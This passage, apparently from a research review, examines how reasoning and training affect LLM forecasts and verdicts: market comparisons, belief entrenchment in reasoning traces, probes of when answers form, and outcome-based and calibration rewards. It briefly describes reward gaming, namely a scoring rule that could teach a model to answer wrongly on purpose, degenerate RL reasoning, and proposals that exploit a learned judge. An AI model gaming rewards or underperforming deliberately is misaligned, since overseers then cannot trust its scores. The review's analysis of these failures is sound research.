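The reasoning models had better Brier scores than Llama 4 Scout, and three of the four were also better calibrated. That is evidence against the idea that reasoning ruins calibration, but it doesn't show that reasoning improves forecasts, because Llama 4 Scout is weaker in many other ways.

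Including the market price in the prompt probably limited the models' confidence considerably. In a smaller test, models forecast almost as well with prices alone as with both prices and news. For outcomes that happened, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did. Llama 4 Scout was the least confident, even when the market price implied near certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely.

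A judge model also rated, out of 5, how well each model used its evidence. GPT-5 scored 0.7 points higher than Llama 4 Scout for its use of sources and 1.9 points higher for combining the evidence. So when models have the same articles, the stronger model's advantage seems to lie mostly in weighing them, which is the skill that matters for open questions.

### Models against markets

Brier scores from different studies aren't comparable, because some sets of questions are harder than others. A forecast made an hour before an event is usually easier than one made a month before. The market price on the same questions gives a common reference. These are the results for OpenAI's models:

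| Questions | Model | Model's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalshi, to October 2025 (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.187 |
| Kalshi, April to May 2026 (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, standard agent | 0.103 | 0.106 |
| | GPT-5.4, structured agent | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Polymarket, April to May 2026 (Cao and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, standard agent | 0.134 | 0.149 |
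| | GPT-5.4, structured agent | 0.123 | 0.149 |

In late 2025, the best model in this comparison forecast as well as the market, and by the spring of 2026 a model with a good procedure forecast better. Changing the procedure improved GPT-5.4's score on Kalshi by more than the standard agent's lead over the market.

These leads are less solid than they look. GPT-5 could see the market price, so it only had to improve on it, and an agent that searches the web may also find the price. In the 2026 test, 369 of the 562 Polymarket questions were about whether a price would pass some threshold. One stock market rally could decide dozens of these, so they amount to far fewer than 369 independent tests. GPT-5's edge was also small, and betting on its forecasts would have lost money, returning 94 cents for every dollar.

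A market price differs from the judgment of the best human forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that frontier models still trailed groups of experienced forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that scores people and models on the same questions. Those models were much older than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's record was mixed on the FutureSim questions that also had markets on Polymarket. It was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential run-off, but did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary by-election. On Nepal's next prime minister, its forecasts moved in the same direction as the market's but a little later, partly because its archive had no social media posts.

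Yang and colleagues found that several leading models beat the market when an event was still far off, but the market overtook them in the final hours as traders reacted to breaking news. The early forecasts most resemble open questions, because no report is about to settle them and the forecaster has to judge from what is already known.

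## Reasoning traces: does deliberation change the verdict, and in which direction?

Readers of a model's reasoning trace can check whether the verdict changed as the model reasoned, and in which direction, without waiting for an outcome. Some patterns of change are a sign of bad reasoning whatever the truth is.

### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance but expects that another hour of thought will bring her to 80%. She should then say 80% now. More generally, a rational reasoner's present belief equals the average of the beliefs she might hold later, which is called the *martingale property*. This rules out an average change that she could have predicted from her present belief, but it allows lopsided changes. For example, she might have a four-in-five chance of rising from 70% to 75% and a one-in-five chance of falling to 50%, which average out to 70%.

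He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test that needs no correct answers. They recorded a model's belief b at successive steps of its reasoning, along with the change Δb at each step, and fitted a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error.

The slope β₁ is the *Martingale Score*, which is zero for a rational reasoner. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, or at least to rise less, which He and colleagues treat as belief entrenchment. If it is negative, beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle. A score of zero doesn't prove that the reasoning is good, because a model that never changes its beliefs also scores zero. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian learning.

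### Beliefs that drift outwards

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The models made forecasts on questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They judged contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. They also read papers' abstracts and reviews and said whether the ICLR conference should accept each paper. Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a prompt to question its own opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for what it already believed.

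That makes 54 combinations, and the score was positive in 51 of them. The last column below shows how far a belief of 0.80 would drift in five steps if the slope stayed the same and beliefs moved away from a midpoint of 0.5:

| Questions | Average score per step | 0.80 after five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.86 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.95 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 0.99 |

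For forecasts, the distance from the midpoint grows by 3.7% at each step, so a belief that starts at 0.8 reaches about 0.86 after five steps (0.5 + 0.3 × 1.037⁵). If the event had an 80% chance, that drift would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.004, while drifting to 0.99 would raise it by 0.036. The drift is therefore most worrying on questions that nobody can check.

The paper-review average should be 0.057, not 0.086. The scores in He and colleagues' table average 0.086 only if the three negative ones count as positive. All three came from the prompt to argue only for the existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest. Perhaps those beliefs started so close to 0 or 1 that they had little room to become more extreme. Without that prompt, the average is about 0.087.

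Telling models to question themselves made almost no difference overall (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions). Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides seemed to help on forecasts, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. But on paper review the debates averaged 0.14 per step, more than ordinary reasoning. A turn in a debate may be longer than a paragraph of reasoning, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

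### Entrenchment or overdue confidence?

A positive slope shows that something is wrong with the sequence of beliefs, but the fault may lie in the first belief rather than the reasoning. Suppose half the events in a set have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance. A model starts at 0.7 for the likely events and 0.3 for the unlikely ones, then reasons its way to 0.9 and 0.1. Its high beliefs rise by 0.2 and its low ones fall by 0.2, so the slope is 1, far steeper than anything He and colleagues found. Yet its expected Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09.

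Now suppose the events really had chances of 70% and 30%. The same movement gives the same slope, but the expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. To tell the two cases apart, we would need the Brier scores of the first and last beliefs in the same runs.

He and colleagues plotted something close to this, the change in the distance between the belief and the outcome. On average, the models' beliefs ended slightly closer to the truth. But overconfidence can also reduce the average distance. In the second case above, it falls from 0.42 to 0.34 even though the forecasts get worse, so the result from He and colleagues fits either explanation.

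The other evidence is that, across combinations of model and prompt, Martingale Scores further from zero correlated with worse Brier scores. For ordinary reasoning about forecasts, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. If reasoning had only made sound but underconfident first beliefs more confident, the final beliefs should have scored better than always answering 50%, so this charitable explanation looks unlikely for the most entrenched combinations.

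This is still a comparison between setups, and a model that forecasts badly may also entrench for some unrelated reason. He and colleagues suggest at one point that the link is causal, but all they show is that the correlation persisted after they adjusted for model, prompt and type of question. They also acknowledge that they didn't establish the link for paper review, where acceptance decisions are noisy. Contested opinions offer no measure of accuracy to correlate with entrenchment.

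### Whose belief is it?

In these experiments, GPT-4o read the traces and assigned a probability after each step, because the models didn't state one themselves. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores may partly reflect how it responds to an argument.

GPT-4o also received the whole trace at once, with instructions to rate each step using only the text up to that point. If the conclusion influenced its early ratings, they would lean towards the final belief and seem to predict it, producing a positive slope even without entrenchment. Showing the judge one step at a time would remove this possibility. GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and of 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people, who each rated about twenty questions. But this agreement doesn't rule out the conclusion's influence if every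 judge read the traces in the same way.

Random errors in the ratings have the opposite effect. If a rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so noise makes beliefs appear to fall back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational reasoner would then get a score of

−σ² / (V + σ²),

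where V is the variance of its true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the errors. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for the beliefs and 0.05 for the errors, that comes to −0.06, more than enough to hide an average slope of 0.037. Independent errors therefore can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and may mean that the true ones are higher.

Another limit is that He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained to reason. Their main comparison included only one, DeepSeek R1. It was clearly the least entrenched model, and its beliefs were more likely to move towards the truth, but its scores were still positive in all nine combinations. One model isn't enough to show whether reasoning training reduces entrenchment, but R1's results give no sign that the training makes entrenchment worse.

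### When new evidence arrives

Akke and colleagues found the reverse of entrenchment when models kept receiving new evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments to find, for example, the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. After each batch, they saw the results, reasoned about them and chose again. Another model read the traces and estimated how likely each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

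With a correction for noise, the slopes were negative. The models moved too far towards each new set of results, most of all after the first. This happened even when the prompt disguised the chemistry as an arbitrary puzzle, so it didn't depend on knowledge of the subject.

Akke and colleagues reconcile their result with He and colleagues' by pointing out that the earlier experiments supplied no new data. On that account, a model gives new results too much weight when it has them, but becomes more entrenched in its opinion when it reasons without them, much as GPT-5.5 grew more confident in FutureSim after it stopped receiving news. The two studies also used different models, so the explanation isn't certain. If it is right, entrenchment is the danger when a model judges an argument from a fixed text, since it gets no new data.

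### Forecasters made to answer first

A simpler way to see how reasoning affects a verdict is to ask for the verdict before any reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model its developer trained on forecasting questions. For each question, the model gives a short answer, such as the court where a rapper's first hearing will take place, and a probability that the answer is right. Most prompts in the main test include five news articles.

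To force an answer, the researchers began the model's response with an empty reasoning section and the opening of the answer, so that it had to commit at once. They ran every question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning:

| Questions | Forced answer same as the usual reasoned one | Correlation between stated confidence with and without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | 67% | 0.90 |
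| Al Jazeera news, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera news, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test and by less on the other two sets. When the forced answer was wrong, the answer after reasoning was correct 4% of the time, the same wrong answer 72% of the time, and a different wrong answer the rest of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the candidates the model was considering, which suggests that the model lacked information rather than time to think.

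Sarfati and colleagues also measured how widely the model spread its probability over different answers before it reasoned, and divided the questions into thirds by that spread. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the group with the least spread, from 35% to 39% in the middle group, and from 9% to 13% in the group with the most. They conclude that reasoning is worthwhile mainly in the middle group. But the group with the most spread gained the same four points, and with about a hundred questions in each group, the differences between the gains could easily be due to chance.

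The practical result is better supported. A small classifier used the spread, and similar signals from the forced answer, to select questions for the model to answer immediately. This cut token use by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Stated confidence worked poorly for this selection because it reflected how hard a question was, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

Whether these forecasts became entrenched depends on the measure. The model's stated confidence hardly changed, but on two-thirds of the questions reasoning concentrated more probability on the leading candidate answer. Since accuracy barely improved, much of that added probability went to wrong answers. Althoubi found something similar in mathematics, where reasoning made a model's remaining mistakes more alike.

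Two features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to other verdicts. First, the developer had already trained this model on thousands of resolved questions, which may have improved its immediate answers and left less for reasoning to add. Second, naming a court from a news article mostly requires finding the relevant sentence, while finding the gap in an argument usually requires more. A smaller model in the same family was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the answer and no more than 33% of the time when they didn't.

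The traces also left out some of what influenced the forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompts. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than five points, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt. The effect of adding a fabricated article was much more visible. On 81% of questions the model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it, which resembles the overreaction that Akke and colleagues describe.

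### Where in the trace the answer appears

On harder questions the verdict is much less settled at the start. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues cut off the traces of five open models after each tenth of their length and made the models answer immediately. On GPQA Diamond, the harder part of the GPQA science test, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. It rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, although part of that rise may come from the models stating their conclusions near the end.

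The content of the trace mattered far more than its length. On GPQA and a larger academic test, the full traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points. Random text of the same length changed it by about four points in either direction, and the effect of traces from other questions ranged from a 3-point gain to an 18-point loss. The question's own trace with its words shuffled raised accuracy by up to 11 points, so a little of the benefit may come from the relevant terms alone.

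Reasoning also made some answers worse. On 7% to 11% of GPQA questions, the first answer was right and the last was wrong, though more answers changed from wrong to right.

Ballon and colleagues then gave one model's unsuccessful reasoning to another, usually stronger, model. These are the ranges on GPQA for how often the second model repeated the first one's wrong answer:

| How much of the trace it received | Answering at once | After reasoning further |
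| --- | --- | --- |
| The first 20% | 28–51% | 15–33% |
| The first 80% | 50–66% | 30–57% |

Further reasoning helped at both points, but the longer the model had followed a bad line of thought, the less often it escaped.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the model's final answer. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer of DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b almost from the beginning, well before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning after that point "performative". On GPQA, the answer became detectable gradually, at roughly the rate at which the written reasoning approached it, especially in R1. Stopping once the probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on GPQA, with similar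 accuracy.

Visible changes of mind, such as backtracking and sudden realizations, reflected internal ones. They appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift, although the visible change and the shift in the probe didn't consistently happen at the same moment.

On tasks that require a series of steps, a model may not have an answer early in its reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. With one digit left to count, a probe predicted the model's answer no better than chance (51%). Right after the model counted the last digit, the probe's accuracy was 94%. On common-sense and knowledge questions, the probe could detect a rough answer early, but that answer was less accurate than the one the model gave when it answered directly, which suggests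 that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a probe may pick up what the model is about to write, which may differ from what it will conclude. Forced answers avoid this problem because the model has to choose, and in Boppana and colleagues' experiments they gave similar results to the probes.

By analogy, a verdict on a critique should form late if it depends on working out what a premise implies, and early if it is a general impression of quality. Cooper and colleagues found that switching on thinking barely changed how well models ranked critiques. This could mean that the verdicts form early, or that thinking improves some verdicts and worsens others, so the effects cancel out. Comparing forced and reasoned ratings of the same critiques would show which, even without the experts' scores.

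### Reasoning as a source of confidence

Deliberation can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer, if it makes the model's stated confidence a better guide to whether that answer is right. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 270 questions, mostly mathematics and factual recall. They made it reason for longer with the "Wait" method that Ghosal and colleagues used, then asked for an answer and a confidence percentage.

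ROC-AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, and up to 0.88 with longer reasoning. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised it from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy hardly changed (51% to 53%).

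Podolak and Verma think the model's estimate of its uncertainty comes from the alternatives it writes down. A trace that mentions London before giving Cambridge as the answer contains a reason for doubt that a one-word answer doesn't. To test this, they gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it estimate which answer would follow. The uncertainty in its estimates separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the first model's stated confidence did (0.84 compared with 0.85).

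Podolak and Verma also argue that the model has no usable sense of its uncertainty until it reasons. Sarfati and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because their smaller forecaster's activations already contained that information before it reasoned. A probe reading those activations scored about 0.76, the same as the confidence the model stated after reasoning. The forecaster's prompts also told it that its probabilities would be graded with a version of the Brier score, so it may have learned to report its uncertainty directly, whereas Podolak and Verma's model had to reason in writing first.

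Ballon and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable. Confidence rose on right and wrong answers alike, and the gap between the two stayed about the same on GPQA and shrank for most models on the larger test. But they measured the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, which tends to rise as a trace approaches its conclusion. Podolak and Verma asked for a percentage and prompted the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. The results may differ because reasoning towards an answer is not the same as reasoning about how likely that answer is to be wrong. This fits the results from FutureSim, where GPT-5.5 became less overconfident at higher effort and the models spent much of their reasoning on choosing probabilities.

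A model can get better at ranking answers and still be poorly calibrated. Podolak and Verma's model reported about 80% confidence on the answers it got wrong. Sarfati and colleagues' smaller forecaster was right only 70% of the time when it reported 93% confidence.

Podolak and Verma also got this signal without long reasoning, by sampling ten short answers to each question and measuring how much they varied. With about the same number of tokens, this separated right from wrong answers better overall than 200 tokens of reasoning did (0.88 compared with 0.72), although the reasoning produced more right answers. Both methods depend on the model producing alternative answers, so neither helps with a mistake it makes every time.

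## Training studies: can deliberated verdicts be taught back to the model?

Four results together would show that the amplification loop works on judgment. The model's deliberated verdicts must be better than its first verdicts. After training on the deliberated verdicts, the model must keep that gain when it answers immediately. A second round of deliberation and training must improve the verdicts further. Finally, the gains must appear when the verdicts are compared with a standard the model didn't produce, such as an outcome or an expert's rating, because the model's agreement with itself would also rise if it had only become more consistent.

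The Hex experiments provide nearly all the evidence we would want on whether deliberated verdicts can be taught back to a model. The network kept the gain from searching, a new round of search added more, and the rules of the game determined who had won.

Most research on training judgment uses outside labels, such as test results, citations or journal decisions, so the improvement comes from the labels rather than from deliberation. These studies can still show whether judgment can be trained, and whether models that reason before giving a verdict do better than models that predict the label directly.

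### Predicting which research succeeds

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. The model reads a research goal and two ideas, without names, dates or results, and predicts which idea scored higher. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea whichever one comes first, so random guessing would score 25%.

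They trained Qwen3-8B in several ways. One version learned to output only the label. The others learned by reinforcement learning to reason first, and most of them began by imitating either reasoning from GPT-5 or explanations taken from the original papers. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two variants of the reinforcement learning method. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same leaderboards, on pairs from other fields, and on a test set that a different team had built:

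| Training | Same leaderboards | Other fields | Independent set | Reasoning after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% | None |
| DAPO | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% | Three or four repeated sentences |
| Papers' explanations, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% | Coherent |
| GPT-5's reasoning, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% | Coherent |
| Papers' explanations, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% | Short and often superficial |

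Predicting the label directly worked best on the leaderboards used in training. On the two outside sets, the best reasoning version led by three to four points. That lead may not show that reasoning helps a model generalize, because this version had cut its reasoning down to justifications such as one idea being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The runner-up on the independent set had stopped reasoning partway through training, and when Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, it padded them with repetition. Neither version that reasoned coherently beat direct prediction on that set.

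Reinforcement learning may transfer better than imitating labels, whether or not the model reasons before answering. To test this, a study would need to use reinforcement learning to train a model that gives the label without any reasoning.

In the same tests, GPT-5 without further training rose in accuracy from 57.7% at low effort to 59.6% at medium and 61.1% at high. On the other fields, its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 46.0%. These gains from deliberation are small, and they were measured against real results. However, GPT-5's original training data may have included some of the papers, so part of the extra effort could have gone into recalling which method won.

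Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' decisions as labels in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced each published article to a pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, then asked models which of four prestige tiers the journal belonged to. In management research, models trained on 4,479 examples to output only the tier were right on 55% to 59% of 120 new pitches, where guessing would score 25%. Eleven frontier models averaged 31%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 42% on the pitches where the vote wasn't tied.

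Reasoning did not improve scores in this study. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before choosing a tier scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to output the tier directly. GPT-5.5, without special training, scored 31.2% with high reasoning and 32.3% with reasoning off, across 1,520 pitches in eight fields. Gong and colleagues suggest that research taste is tacit and gets worse when a judge puts it into words, as in the jam study.

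The 40.3% may have a simpler explanation. Direct training shows the model the right tier for every pitch, while a failed attempt in reinforcement learning rules out only one of the four tiers. A model that seldom picks the right tier therefore has little to learn from in reinforcement learning. This difference can't explain the GPT-5.5 result, which involved no training.

The gap between 59% and 31% also exaggerates how badly untrained models judge research. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven frontier models never used the lowest tier. When asked to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. Much of what models learned from fine-tuning was probably where journals draw the lines between tiers, which they can't deduce by thinking longer.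 The tier is also a rough measure of an idea's quality, since journals also judge the methods and results that the pitches left out.

The largest of these studies, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and labelled the paper with more citations as the better one. The judge model reasons about the two titles and abstracts, then chooses, and earns a reward of 1 if it picks the more-cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above GPT-5.4 at 81.6%.

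The trained judge also improved on a type of label it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on pairs of conference submissions labelled by review score rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. Training on one outside standard can therefore improve agreement with another, though citations and review scores may both favour fashionable topics. The main experiments didn't train a judge to answer without reasoning, so they don't show what the reasoning contributed.

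### Rewarding forecasts by their outcomes

Forecasts can be scored against outcomes, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions in chronological order, giving it news headlines from before each forecast. The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed.

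On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.199. An ensemble of seven runs, trained on an additional 100,000 program-generated questions, reached 0.190. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151, so the ensemble closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

The standard training recipe made the model overconfident. Like R1-Zero's training, it divides each attempt's reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With this division, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

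Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out why. They show that, in large groups, the division makes training aim at the wrong probabilities. It replaces the true probability of each outcome, q, with a value proportional to

q / σ,

where σ is the spread of the group's rewards when that outcome occurs.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and a model's forecasts already cluster closely around 0.8. If the event happens, the forecasts are off by about 0.2. If it doesn't, they are off by about 0.8, and because the penalty is squared, small differences between forecasts then change the reward four times as much. That larger spread gives the rare misses the weight they need to keep the model calibrated, and the division cancels it. Training now pushes the forecasts towards

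(0.8 / 0.2) / (0.8 / 0.2 + 0.2 / 0.8) = 0.94.

Once the forecasts reach 0.94, the same calculation gives an even higher target, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would drift towards certainty. This resembles belief entrenchment, but the training recipe causes it rather than the reasoning. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the division made the probabilities worse and left the accuracy of the top answer about the same.

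For their own system, they train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a dated news archive and forecast each event on several dates. Their version of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible answers, so it ranges from 0 (best) to 2. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers saved the articles the model collected before and after training, and gave each collection to several models that couldn't search. When both versions of GLM read the same articles, the trained one scored better by about 0.06. When the same model read both collections, the articles from the trained version improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than from finding it.

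Without articles, the trained version still led by 0.035, more than half of its lead with them. It may have learned how often various kinds of events happen, or how confident to be in its guesses. Both are useful, but it could learn them without getting better at reasoning about the case at hand.

The same experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, without further training, at two effort settings. High effort lowered its score from 0.656 to 0.624, a drop about a third as large as the one training produced for GLM. As in FutureSim, the model could search as well as think, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation.

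Good evidence seems to make training more effective. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The maximum score is 100, and always answering 50% earns 0. When the model received Mantic's background research and tools for building a probability distribution, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best frontier model in the comparison. Without the research and tools, training added only 3 points. The larger gain also levelled off with further training.

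It is harder to establish whether trained forecasters also reason better. Sarfati and colleagues found only a small gain from reasoning in a trained forecaster. Training may have moved the benefit into the first verdict, as the amplification loop requires, or reasoning may never have helped this model much. Running the same test on the model before its forecasting training would distinguish between these explanations.

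### Rewards for calibration

A reward for right answers alone treats a lucky guess and a justified answer alike. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after reasoning, and changed the reward to

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns most by stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p². Honest confidence therefore pays, and so does choosing the answer most likely to be right.

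Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has both properties. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.31. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so training could teach a model to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, at almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the original model's calibration error was 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21.

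One proposed reason for the improvement is that the model writes about its uncertainty. But a separate classifier, which read finished solutions and wrote nothing, was nearly as well calibrated (0.07 on the original questions and 0.24 on the others). On the other questions, the written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.68 against the classifier's 0.58.

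The p² reward gives a model little incentive to guess on hard questions, where even a good answer is unlikely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used an equivalent reward on questions from the news, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, and their model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. When they added a full point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward for a 10% guess to 0.11, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

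Rewarding accuracy alone left the model's stated confidence so poorly calibrated that it scored lower than stating zero confidence on every question would have. With the combined reward, the final 8-billion-parameter model also became better calibrated on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting, but those tests have answer keys. Calculating a calibration reward requires knowing whether each answer was right, so for verdicts on critiques, a developer could only train on checkable questions and hope that the calibration carries over.

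### When a model supplies the reward

Without outside labels, the reward has to come from a model. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a "self-rewarding" language model that wrote several answers to each request, scored them, and learned to prefer the ones it had scored highest. After each of several rounds, its answers won more comparisons with another model's answers, though the main judge was itself a language model. Its scores also came to agree slightly better with human rankings, an early sign that judgment can improve over more than one round. But the process started from human-rated examples, and the model trained on its preferred answers, not on verdicts reached by longer deliberation.

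Tong and colleagues similarly used their citation-trained judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. The model wrote a group of ideas for each prompt, a small version of the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Three other language models then voted on whether the trained model's ideas had more potential than the original model's, and the trained model won 81.5% of the time.

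It still won 73.0% of the time when the judge that supplied the reward had no citation training, so most of the apparent gain didn't depend on citations. A judge without that training may already be able to identify promising ideas, or training with its rewards may teach a style that language models rate highly. The vote can't distinguish between these explanations because language models cast all the votes and nobody carried out the research, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

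*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares a model's rewards with real results. The model learns to propose research, and its reward is a prediction of how each proposal would turn out. The researchers periodically carried out some of the proposals and added the results to the records used to make the predictions.

With these updates, the predictions picked the better of two proposals 61% to 69% of the time. Without them, accuracy appears to have fallen from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers rescored proposals from the updated system using the original records, accuracy on those same proposals fell from 61% to 46%. Training had produced proposals on which the original predictions no longer worked, so a judge's accuracy before training is weak evidence of whether it is safe to train against.

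Distilling verdicts puts less optimization pressure on the judge than this does. A model trained to copy its deliberated verdicts also copies their mistakes, but the training doesn't search for outputs that exploit those mistakes. Repeated rounds could still compound the mistakes, and the research system stayed accurate only because new experiments kept correcting it.

### The missing experiment

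The table shows how far the evidence goes for each kind of question:

| Questions | Does deliberation beat the first verdict? | Does the gain survive distillation, and does a second round add more? | Available outside standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts | Yes for some models, partly through better searching | No direct evidence | Outcomes |
| Comparing research ideas | Small gains for GPT-5 and, in *TASTE*, for Claude Fable 5 | No direct evidence | Test results, researchers' preferences |
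| Predicting journal tier | No gain for GPT-5.5 | No direct evidence | Journals' decisions |
| Rating philosophical critiques | No clear gain | No direct evidence | Experts' ratings |

None of the training studies taught a model to give its own deliberated verdicts immediately. Mule and colleagues came closest by training Qwen3-8B to imitate GPT-5's reasoning on 1,369 pairs that GPT-5 had judged correctly. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing. But this taught a small model to write like a larger one rather than teaching a model its own conclusions.

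Forecasting is the easiest place to run the full test. A developer could collect a model's first and deliberated forecasts on unresolved questions, train the model to give the deliberated forecasts without deliberating, and score all the forecasts once the questions resolve. The training would not use the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may already appear in a model's training data, a problem that using unresolved questions avoids.

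The gain from a second round of training would be the hardest to measure. Suppose events have a 70% chance, and one round of training moves the model's forecasts from 0.6 to 0.7. The Brier score improves by 0.01 on average, and this improvement reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions. If a later round only moves forecasts from 0.65 to 0.7, reaching the same threshold takes about 1,340 questions, more than Turtel and colleagues had in their test set.
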